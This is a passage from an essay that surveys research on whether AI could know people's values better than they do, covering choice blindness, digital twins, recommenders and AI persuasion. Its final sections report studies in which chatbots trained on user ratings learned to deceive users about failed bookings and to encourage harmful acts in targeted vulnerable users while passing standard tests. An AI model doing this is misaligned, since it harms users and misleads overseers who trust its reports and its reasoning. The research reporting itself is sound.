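But the size of the bias is disputed. In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of it comes from how researchers ask their questions. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, which uses forecasting studies to criticise Paul's views on experiences like parenthood, outlines the argument. People can accurately predict how they will feel *about* an event, but many studies compare that prediction with how they later feel in general. Suppose Ana predicts that her happiness will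 be 3 out of 10 a week after an orchestra rejects her. A week later, she rates her happiness in general at 7, because she has had a nice day, but at 4 when she thinks about the rejection. Her prediction is off by four points on the first measure and one point on the second. Wilson and Gilbert defended the impact bias in a reply, and Levine's group answered them.

Even if Levine and colleagues are right, Ana still makes an error that could affect her choices. Her decision whether to audition depends on how she expects the whole following week to go, and she is four points too gloomy about that. She can predict how she would feel when thinking about the rejection, but she overestimates how often she would think about it. This fits the results of *Using emotion to guide decisions*, which studied real decisions, such as how medical students ranked residency programmes and whether people travelled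 as Covid-19 declined. Participants forecast the intensity of their emotions more accurately than the frequency or duration, and they said intensity was also what they relied on most. Medical students who forecast intensity more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes several months later, although this is only a correlation.

*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* argues that it is too simple to say that people generally mispredict how intense their feelings will be. Some studies have found that people underestimate their future feelings, and others that people forecast them accurately. The paper also notes that 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words like "error", "bias" and "failure" in their titles, so researchers have mostly looked for mistakes. An adviser who told everyone to expect milder feelings would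 probably improve many forecasts but make some accurate ones worse.

### A stranger's report

The speed-dating experiment in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), by Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues, is the closest to a direct test of Mill's claim. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy a five-minute date with a male student, using either information about him or only another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. Predictions based on the other woman's report were more accurate. A second experiment, with 88 undergraduates, found the same when participants predicted their reactions to a peer's evaluation. The speed-dating sample was small. The abstract gives the number as 25 and Time magazine gives it as 33, perhaps because some of the women only supplied reports.

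This is a problem for Mill's argument, because the report contained nothing about the woman who used it. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concluded that it is better to know how much someone else enjoyed an experience than to know anything about the experience itself. That seems too strong. How much someone enjoys five minutes with a student probably depends a lot on the student, and the women were at a similar stage of life. Another violinist's report would be less useful to Ana in deciding whether to give up her evenings for a quartet, because that decision depends on what else she would like to do with them.

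The experiment also doesn't show that anyone should have taken the decision away from these women. They made the better predictions themselves once they had the right evidence, so they had lacked a good source of advice. But participants wrongly believed that information about the event would help them more than this advice, and Time reports that people still preferred their own predictions after seeing how poor those were. If Ana is like them, she might ignore an AI's best advice. A defender of the claim could use this as a reason for the AI to act on her behalf instead of only advising her, but the AI would still have to count what she loses by not deciding for herself.

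Forecasting experiments can show that people mispredict their feelings, because researchers can compare each forecast with what the person later feels. On a hedonist view of well-being, such errors are good evidence that a better-informed observer could help, but they are weaker evidence about values. Ana may correctly predict that an hour of practicing scales will bore her and still think it is worth doing.

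### Explaining a choice one did not make

Reports of values and preferences can't be checked against a later event, the way a predicted feeling can be checked against the actual feeling. When someone's answers are unstable, there are two possible explanations. They may have a settled value and be misreading it, in which case a better observer could read it for them. Or they may have had no settled value before being asked, in which case no observer could have been right about it.

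Some of the most striking evidence of instability comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The experimenter showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

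Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers also counted anything they said in an interview afterwards. They were no better at noticing when the two faces were clearly different. Most went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that applied only to the face they were holding, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that applied only to the face they had picked, such as a smile when the woman in the photo they now held looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

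The same group has since found this effect with other kinds of choice. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) let shoppers at a supermarket tasting stall choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers tried their favourite again. In a 2012 survey about moral issues then under debate in Sweden, participants noticed only about half the time when their answers had been reversed. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people can also make the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement.

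The experimenter in these studies knew what the participants had chosen better than they did, but only from watching them choose. An accurate record of what someone picked a minute ago falls far short of knowing what they value.

Participants were probably also less blind to the swaps than they seemed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a 2025 paper from Tübingen and Zurich, tested 64 people on a computer while measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them, and they often failed to report swaps they had noticed. The paper concludes that people are reluctant to speak up. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this, since its participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which makes a mistake easier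 to point out.

This doesn't settle the matter. In an earlier eye-tracking study, the Lund researchers reported that pupils did not widen when people missed a swap. Some comparisons in the 2025 paper involve very few people, and its first experiment asked participants to guess which of two photographs had scored higher in a competition, which depends on other people's taste rather than their own. Even so, the conflicting results are a good reason not to treat the original 13% as the share of people who knew what they had chosen.

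*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a choice blindness test in which 50 people compared AI-written texts, as annotators do to help companies train chatbots. In such a test, the option a person chose is secretly swapped for the one they rejected. An annotator who notices the swap and says nothing produces the same wrong label as one who doesn't notice. Some participants could not identify the swap, yet justified their choice with reasons that fitted the text they had originally preferred. An AI that knew only their labels would learn the wrong preference, but an AI with complete information could find what remained of the original preference in those reasons.

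### Do people come to prefer what they think they chose?

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 40 people, then asked them to choose from all the pairs again without any swaps. When there had been no swap the first time, participants picked the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they picked their original choice only 56.6% of the time, or 43.8% if they hadn't noticed the swap. At the end, they rated each face separately on a 10-point scale. The face they had originally chosen scored 1.2 points higher than the rejected one when there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points higher after a swap.

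Extra time spent looking at the rejected face explains only part of the shift. In a second experiment with another 40 people, half looked at the rejected face for ten seconds without being misled about which one they had chosen. They picked their original face again 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% in the group whose choices had been swapped.

This design avoids a flaw in many older studies. Psychologists had long asked people to rate several paintings, choose between two with similar ratings, and then rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating usually rose and the other's fell, which looked like evidence that choosing changes what people like. But M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen found the same pattern when people chose after both sets of ratings, too late for the choice to influence them. Stable preferences explain this if every rating is slightly inaccurate, because the choice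 gives more information about which painting the person liked all along.

An experimenter can rule this explanation out by deciding the outcome at random, because the choice then contains no information about the person's taste. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of these methods, makes the same point about "blind" choices, in which people don't know what they are choosing between. In one such study, people thought they were picking between holiday destinations flashed too fast to see, but the screen showed only nonsense symbols. They then gave a higher rating to the destination they had supposedly picked, and a follow-up found some of these changes three years later.

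So these experiments can distinguish a preference that changed from a stable one that researchers measured badly, and they show that preferences sometimes change. They can't show whether people had a settled preference before the first choice. The 93.3% figure suggests that they did, but people may simply have repeated a choice they remembered making. The 43.8% figure is close to chance. The swap may have weakened a real preference, or people may never have had much of one, especially since they may have missed the swaps they cared least about.

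Johansson and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants never had preferences, because the same reasoning would imply that half of the people in the Swedish survey had no real views on prominent moral issues. The warning is fair, but many people probably hold their opinions on such issues loosely enough that a clear argument, or a misleading form, would change their minds.

### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

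In a preference reversal, people rank the same two options differently depending on how they are asked. In the classic case, published by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971, people chose between a bet with a high chance of a small prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but asked for more money to sell the riskier one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with real money and stricter controls, but found it again.

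Some reversals look like misreadings. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who assessed them separately favoured the first, while people who saw them side by side favoured the second. People can't easily tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without a comparison, so the side-by-side judgement is better informed, and an AI could reasonably follow it. But with the bets, people have the same information when they choose as when they set a price, so an observer has no obvious reason to prefer one answer, as with the two wordings of Ana's lottery.

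Ariely and colleagues tested whether people know what things are worth to them in money. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products, such as wine and a cordless keyboard, for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy something. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The students ranked the products consistently even though these amounts were arbitrary, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, whatever their number.

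Unfamiliarity with the products might explain those results, so the next experiment used an experience that participants had just had. The researchers played 132 people an unpleasant high-pitched sound. They asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked another about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to a third. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group given no price. Everyone asked for more for longer sounds, and the gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds.

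An auction didn't remove the effect of an arbitrary starting price either. When 53 students bid against each other to be paid for listening to sounds, bids converged within each group, but around a level that depended on the group's starting price. The average payment for a sound was 59 cents in the groups that started at a dollar and 8 cents in the groups that started at 10 cents.

Ariely and colleagues write that the business students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve personal values". The prices alone don't show which is true. Suppose each person has a true price for the sound, and hearing a suggested price moves their answer a fixed fraction of the way from the true price to the suggested one. The averages of 40 and 60 cents then imply a fraction of about one half and an average true price of 69 cents. But people who heard no suggestion asked for 44 cents on average. A more complicated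 model could fit all three figures, so the mismatch doesn't refute the idea of a true price, but an observer who believed in one would have little idea what it was.

The repeated trials give some evidence that participants had no true price for hearing the sound. If they had one and misjudged it at first, hearing the sound again and again should have helped them correct the mistake, but they did not correct it. However, they may have been trying to stay consistent with their first answer, in which case they would learn very little from nine rounds. In another experiment, the first suggested price continued to affect people's answers more than later ones did, which fits this explanation.

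Other results suggest that participants had a stable sense of how annoying the sound was but didn't know how to convert it into dollars. After one experiment, 90 students ranked the sound against ten other nuisances, including missing a bus and finding that the milk was off. The suggested price, which had raised average demands from $3.55 to $5.76, made no difference to the ranking.

The problem also appeared in a final experiment that didn't involve money. At Berkeley, 59 people chose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. The researchers first asked some whether they would prefer one minute of sound to a medium-sized drink, and asked the others about three minutes. Although both groups had tried the drink and the sound, the first group would then put up with an average of 82 seconds of sound to avoid a drink, and the second group 162 seconds. This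 matters for Ana because an AI arranging her evenings would constantly have to trade one thing she cares about against another.

Later attempts to repeat the pricing results have had mixed success. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and reported in 2014 that the suggested price had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The 2003 figures therefore probably overstate how arbitrary people's prices usually are.

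### Where an observer could be right

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person may have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine. If the bottle costs $40, buying it is a mistake, and an observer who knew the range could point that out. At $25, the person could either buy it or not, and whichever they do becomes a precedent for the next bottle.

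This seems a more plausible account of most people than either perfectly settled values or none at all. Some preferences are hardly in doubt. In *Preference change through choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) borrow a comedian's example of an inquisitor who offers heretics "cake or death", and joke that this is one of the last places where economists can rely on people to know what they want. Ana's preference about violin practice may be less settled. If her values are compatible with practising on anything from four to seven evenings in ten, then two is too few, and an AI that got her to four would serve her better than she serves herself. But moving her from four to six would be no further improvement, and if she currently practised on five, the AI would have nothing to correct.

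To find out how wide such a range is, researchers would need to measure a preference several times before interfering with it, then wait to see whether it returns. If Ana's music ratings had stayed level for years, a trick lowered them, and they rose again after she had forgotten the trick, she probably had a settled preference. Most of the experiments above last less than an hour and concern faces, prices and noises. Those on moral and political attitudes come closest to testing values in the full sense. The Choice Blindness Lab's *Publications* page lists a 2018 paper reporting that false beliefs about one's own answers can lastingly change political attitudes.

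An AI with complete information might not need to wait. It could see whether Ana had noticed a swap and kept quiet, and whether she still had her old preference. If she had only a range, it would know that too. But it would have to be careful about running experiments to narrow the range, because measuring any preference might change it, as Johansson and colleagues warn. The best formal methods for inferring rewards involve offering someone dozens of choices, and they rely on the assumption that choosing doesn't change the person's preferences. If Ana picked the quartet in the first round because of how the AI described it, she might keep preferring it in every later round, and the AI would have a precise and consistent record of a preference it had given her.

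## Tests of how well machines predict individual people

Existing systems work from far less than complete information. The most ambitious are digital twins, models built from one person's data to predict that person's answers or choices. Researchers usually make one by giving a large language model a record of what the person has said and instructing it to answer new questions as that person would. If Ana had a good twin, an AI could ask the twin about her evenings instead of Ana, which would avoid changing her preferences by measuring them.

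### Facebook likes and two-hour interviews

In an early study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used data on 86,220 Facebook users to train a statistical model that predicted their scores on a personality questionnaire from the pages they had liked. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the users' own scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in who scores higher than whom and by how much, and 0 would mean no relationship.) With ten likes the model was more accurate than a typical work colleague, but it needed about 300 to do as well as a spouse.

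Accuracy was measured against the users' own questionnaire answers, so the model could beat their friends but not the users themselves. Another result in the paper comes closer to supporting the claim. The model's personality scores predicted some outcomes in the users' lives better than the scores from their own answers did. But this only shows that the model beat five numbers summarizing each person. Someone's likes might reveal that they are fond of cannabis, which a personality test doesn't cover but the person already knows.

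Language models made it possible to base predictions on much richer descriptions of a person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the model's answer matched the person's 68.85% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, their answers matched their earlier ones 81.25% of the time.

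### What normalized accuracy measures

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, a normalized accuracy of about 85%. The division allows for the fact that nobody could reliably predict an answer that the person changes from one week to the next. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the result doesn't mean the twins got 85% of the answers right, as people often assume, and that it covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. The figure doesn't show whether a twin could pass for Ana in conversation with her brother.

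Normalized accuracy can also make a weak prediction look strong. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans with 500 questions and built digital twins of them from most of their answers. The twins predicted the remaining answers with 71.72% accuracy, and the participants repeated their own answers with 81.72% accuracy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a normalized accuracy of about 88%. But random guessing scored 59.17%, which the same division turns into 72%. Guessing scores this high because the scoring gives credit for near misses. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%.

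A better measure is the share of the gap between guessing and the participants' own consistency that the twins closed. They closed 12.55 of the 22.55 points, or about 56%.

Park and colleagues have since repeated their analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and given it survey answers as well as the two-hour interviews. Out of 100 survey questions, these twins match the person on about 73, and the person matches their own earlier answers on about 80. Always choosing the most common answer in the sample would match on 59. The normalized accuracy is now 92%, and the twins' score is two thirds of the way from 59 to 80.

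It still couldn't show that a twin can describe someone more accurately than they describe themselves. As with the chatbot that inferred people's values, a twin would be marked wrong wherever it corrected one of Ana's mistakes about herself, and a twin that repeated all of them would get a perfect score.

A normalized accuracy above 100% is possible, but it wouldn't show superior insight. Suppose Ana's answer to some question depends on her mood, and she says yes on 80% of days. Her answers on two separate days then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A twin that always says yes matches her 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 80/68, or 118%. The twin gets this score because its answers are more consistent than Ana's, and it needs no information about her that she lacks.

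A fairer contest would have Ana and her twin each predict something that hasn't happened yet, such as how many evenings she will practise next month, and compare their predictions with what she does. In the two-week retest, participants were answering questions again, not trying to forecast anything. The twin might well win, given how badly people predict some of their own feelings. That would show that it forecasts her behaviour better than she does, but not that it knows what she values.

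### Does the twin know Ana or people like Ana?

A twin can also do well by giving the answers most people give. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by comparing the full twins with versions of the model that had less information about the person. They invited the people from Toubia and colleagues' survey to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and averaged the results over up to 164 outcomes.

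| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the accuracy came from the language model's general idea of how people answer. The hundreds of personal answers added about one point out of a hundred, and hardly anything compared with using demographic facts alone. They helped more with the correlation, which measures how well the model tells people apart. Suppose Ana rates her attachment to music at 4 out of 7, and a neighbour of the same age and income rates his at 2. A model given only their demographics guesses 3 for both. Full twins might guess 5 for Ana and 3 for the neighbour. Every guess is off by one point, but the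 twins put the two people in the right order.

Even so, a correlation of 0.197 is weak, since it accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but the highest correlation from any version was 0.232. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent.

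Two other studies had better results. In one, *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions withheld from the twins. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590, which corresponds to about 35% of the variation. These results were probably better than Peng and colleagues' partly because the questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, where someone's answers about work and family are often good clues to their other answers. Peng and colleagues' 19 new studies asked about things that the twins' data may barely have covered.

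Park and colleagues' newer twins also seem to be more individual. When the model had only demographic facts, its answers matched those of a generic simulated person 75% of the time and those of the real person 61% of the time. With the interviews and surveys, its answers matched the generic person's 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time. This is partly because the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring another four in ten.

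An average can also hide which people a model gets wrong. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population. That improvement may not come from the posts, because another model, Gemma, was off by only 0.47 without seeing any.

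GPT-4's errors were also uneven. It missed by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter, which is worse than the random draws. Most of the users were quite open, so a model that assumes everyone is open will look accurate on average but badly misjudge anyone who isn't. Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that low average error is no evidence that a model is making individualized predictions. The models they tested are old or small by 2026 standards, and half the users had written fewer than 900 words, so the study is a poor guide to what the best systems can do. The warning about averages applies to any system, and it matters here because someone with unusual values has the most to lose from an AI that treats her as a typical person.

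### Getting the group right and the individual wrong

Researchers often judge twins by whether they reproduce the results of an experiment. In one classic experiment, people are more willing to gamble when the possible outcomes are described as losses than when the same outcomes are described as gains. Ana's responses to the reworded lottery showed such an effect. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the twins from Toubia and colleagues' survey on this experiment and eleven others. The change of wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins roughly predicted the effect on the group.

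The twins did not predict who in the group was more inclined to gamble. Among people who had read the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so randomly reassigning the twins would not have made the predictions noticeably worse. Across the twelve experiments, the median correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.028, and only two correlations were above 0.10.

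Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether twins could replace some of the people in a study. The square of the correlation gives the largest share they could replace. At the median correlation, an unlimited supply of twins would add less to a study of 1,000 people than one more participant would. In the best of the twelve experiments, where the correlation was 0.260, the twins would add as much as about 72 more people. In that experiment, though, the twins' answers as a group moved slightly in the opposite direction from people's.

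These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Wang and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on a study of what American Democrats and Republicans think of each other. They found that newer models and more personal information improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of people a study needs.

Some of the shortfall may come from the people rather than the twins. If Ana had no settled answer to the lottery question, no twin could have predicted what she would say. Answers to single questions like this are probably quite noisy, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that the twin has learned nothing about her.

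### Twins that make fewer mistakes than people

In some experiments, the twins were more rational than people. Toubia and colleagues asked participants to imagine a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. In another task, people had to guess a series of random events. If a red light comes on 70% of the time and a green one 30%, always guessing red is right 70% of the time, while guessing red on 70% of the turns is right only 58%. The twins always used the better strategy, while people used it about 30% of the time.

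In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated these tests with six other models. The models were between 67.8% and 72.0% accurate, about the same as the original twins. They reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects that Toubia and colleagues had tested in people. Correlations between people and their twins on single questions were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

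Toubia and colleagues ask whether such twins should count as "improved" humans. This is close to what the claim requires, since an AI that copied Ana without her errors would satisfy her values better than she does. With the coloured lights, the twin's strategy is better for anyone who wants to guess correctly. But the strategy comes from general knowledge about probability, so the twin would give anybody the same advice, and a textbook could too.

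The vaccine is a harder case. Some of the people who refused it had probably made a mistake, but others may think it worse to die from something they chose to take than from an illness. A twin that accepts the vaccine for them would overrule something they care about. Its answer is an improvement only if someone has already decided that the refusals were errors.

The twins' rationality also makes them worse at predicting what people do when money is at stake. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions by the newer twins with both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 from assuming that everyone made the average choice. People's own choices differed by only 0.21 when they played again, so they were fairly stable and better predictions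 were possible. Giving the twins more personal information improved their predictions of attitudes and personality but not of these choices.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how this turns into behaviour when there are incentives. Ana, for example, would probably tell an interviewer a great deal about the violin, and a twin built from the transcript might practise eight evenings in ten.

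### How much would more information help?

The claim assumes complete information, so it matters whether twins keep improving with more data. In the studies so far, the gains shrink quickly. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked their survey questions by how much people's answers varied, and found that adding the last quarter improved the twins only slightly. Zhang and Ma predicted personality nearly as well from a few relevant answers as from all the data they had.

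Extending this curve to complete information would be a mistake, because all these data consist of things people said about themselves. A hundredth hour of interviews would probably repeat much of the first ninety-nine, while complete information would include things that Ana has never said and may not have noticed. The results suggest that an AI company couldn't get close to complete information just by collecting more questionnaires.

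Recordings of brain activity come closest to a different kind of data. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories. They trained a decoder for each person that could roughly paraphrase a new story while the person heard it or silently imagined telling it. A decoder trained on one person's brain was of little use on another's, and participants could stop their own decoder from working by thinking about something else.

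Electrodes inside the brain give much better results. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported a system that turned the attempted speech of a man with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, into text with up to 97.5% accuracy. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that four people with severe paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

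These systems recover only words that someone is hearing, trying to say or deliberately rehearsing. If Ana thought "I really should practise" at eight o'clock, a future version might pick up the sentence, but it wouldn't reveal whether she meant it or how she would respond to hearing a good quartet in March. For the claim to hold, the AI would have to know both.

### Patients who can't choose for themselves

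When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what treatment the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates, mostly close relatives, tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

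This leaves a lot of room for a machine to do better. In 2007, the same three researchers reported that a simple rule based on what most people want seemed to predict patients' answers about as well as their relatives did. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writings, messages and past medical decisions. They argue that such a predictor is feasible and ethically desirable, but they didn't test one on patients. The results from digital twins are a reason for caution. A predictor might score better than relatives by relying on what patients of a certain age usually want, and it would then be wrong about a patient who wanted something else.

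Even an excellent predictor would only weakly support the claim. It only has to be more accurate than a worried daughter who is right two times out of three, because the patient can't take part in the comparison. The standard of success is again what the patient said when they were well. If they misjudged what life with a disability would be like, as people may well do, the predictor would reproduce the mistake.

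### Letting a machine choose

None of these digital-twin studies had the twin make a choice that its human then had to live with. Researchers could, for example, let some people choose a weekend course and have a twin choose for others, then ask everyone months later how satisfied they were. They would need a third group who all got the most popular course, because Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a model might do nearly as well without knowing anything about the person.

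If the twin's group were the happiest, that would be the best evidence so far that a machine can choose better for people than they can for themselves, at least when choosing weekend courses. But satisfaction would be an imperfect measure, because people can defend choices they never made, as in the choice blindness experiments. If Ana's twin put her on a pottery course by mistake, she might well report in the spring that she had always wanted to try pottery. To check this, the researchers would have to know how much she had cared about pottery before the twin chose it.

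## Trials and field data on AI systems that influence what people want

If Ana came to love pottery because her twin had put her on the course, the twin's choice would look wise. An AI rewarded for satisfying people can therefore earn more reward by changing what they want, and the mathematical models show when it would. To find out whether real systems do this, researchers have simulated users, randomly assigned people to different AIs, and studied products already in use. A simulation shows only what a training method would produce if people behaved as the researchers assumed. A randomized trial can show that an AI changed real people, though usually in artificial conditions. Data from products show how people use AI in ordinary life, but rarely show cause and effect.

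### Simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to test a recommender system's incentive to change people's tastes. It came out two years before the DR-MDP and involved some of the same researchers. Each user's taste was an angle on a circle and started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes were near two other angles chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting tastes towards those angles. Users also adjusted their tastes towards whatever they expected to see.

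The table gives the average total score of three recommenders by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Users' preferences at each moment | Users' initial preferences | Preferences users would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead and is rewarded by all three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

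Planning ahead gave users more of what they wanted at the time, but almost nothing of what they had wanted at the start. The third recommender was bound to do better in the last two columns, because its training rewarded those results. The more informative result is how much engagement it gave up, about 30% compared with the recommender that planned ahead without restriction.

A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to estimate them from past choices. The model correctly identified which recommender was worse, but it estimated the harmful recommender's score in the last column as 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. A company relying on that estimate might have concluded that its recommender was serving people reasonably well.

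These results depend on how the researchers designed the users. The researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to change people, and they say not every real setting will do so. The "preferences" are also just whatever determines the next click, which is very different from what Ana cares about for its own sake.

Language models gave researchers a more realistic way to study the problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small chatbot with ordinary safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Some users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to take drugs or commit violence. Others wanted to book a flight and gave bad ratings when told that the booking had failed. Within a few rounds of training,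 the chatbot was encouraging the first group and telling the second that failed bookings had succeeded.

Because most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, Williams and colleagues changed their simulation so that only 2% of therapy users did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them harmful advice, while treating nearly everyone else properly. It scored the same as before the training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

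Much of this exploited wishes that users already had. Another experiment comes closer to engineering a preference. Its simulated users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot made them much more likely to do it by leaving out the drawbacks. The users enjoyed smoking and gave better ratings afterwards, so the influence was a by-product of seeking approval rather than an aim in itself.

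Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. When a second AI removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking customers out of travelling. In its written reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model really reaches its answers, but it suggests that an AI's explanations are a poor way to check whether it is serving someone's values. If an AI had changed Ana's values to make her easier to please, it might give a long and apparently sincere account of how it had been serving them all along.

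Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, but tested no real users. When they had the chatbot plan up to ten steps ahead, training became unstable and harm did not increase much. They therefore showed that a chatbot can learn to exploit people for immediate reward, but not that it can learn to give up reward now to change people for later gain, as the AI does with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

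### AI that tries to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared human persuaders with AI systems instructed to change people's minds, over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved ratings about 13 points further than a conversation on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics. Ordinary people recruited online moved them 4.7 points.

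The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster, rather than by understanding people better. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true, and people were poor at noticing the false ones. An AI might therefore be able to change Lars's mind without selecting only true considerations.

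These effects mostly faded. When 2,782 participants rated the policy proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

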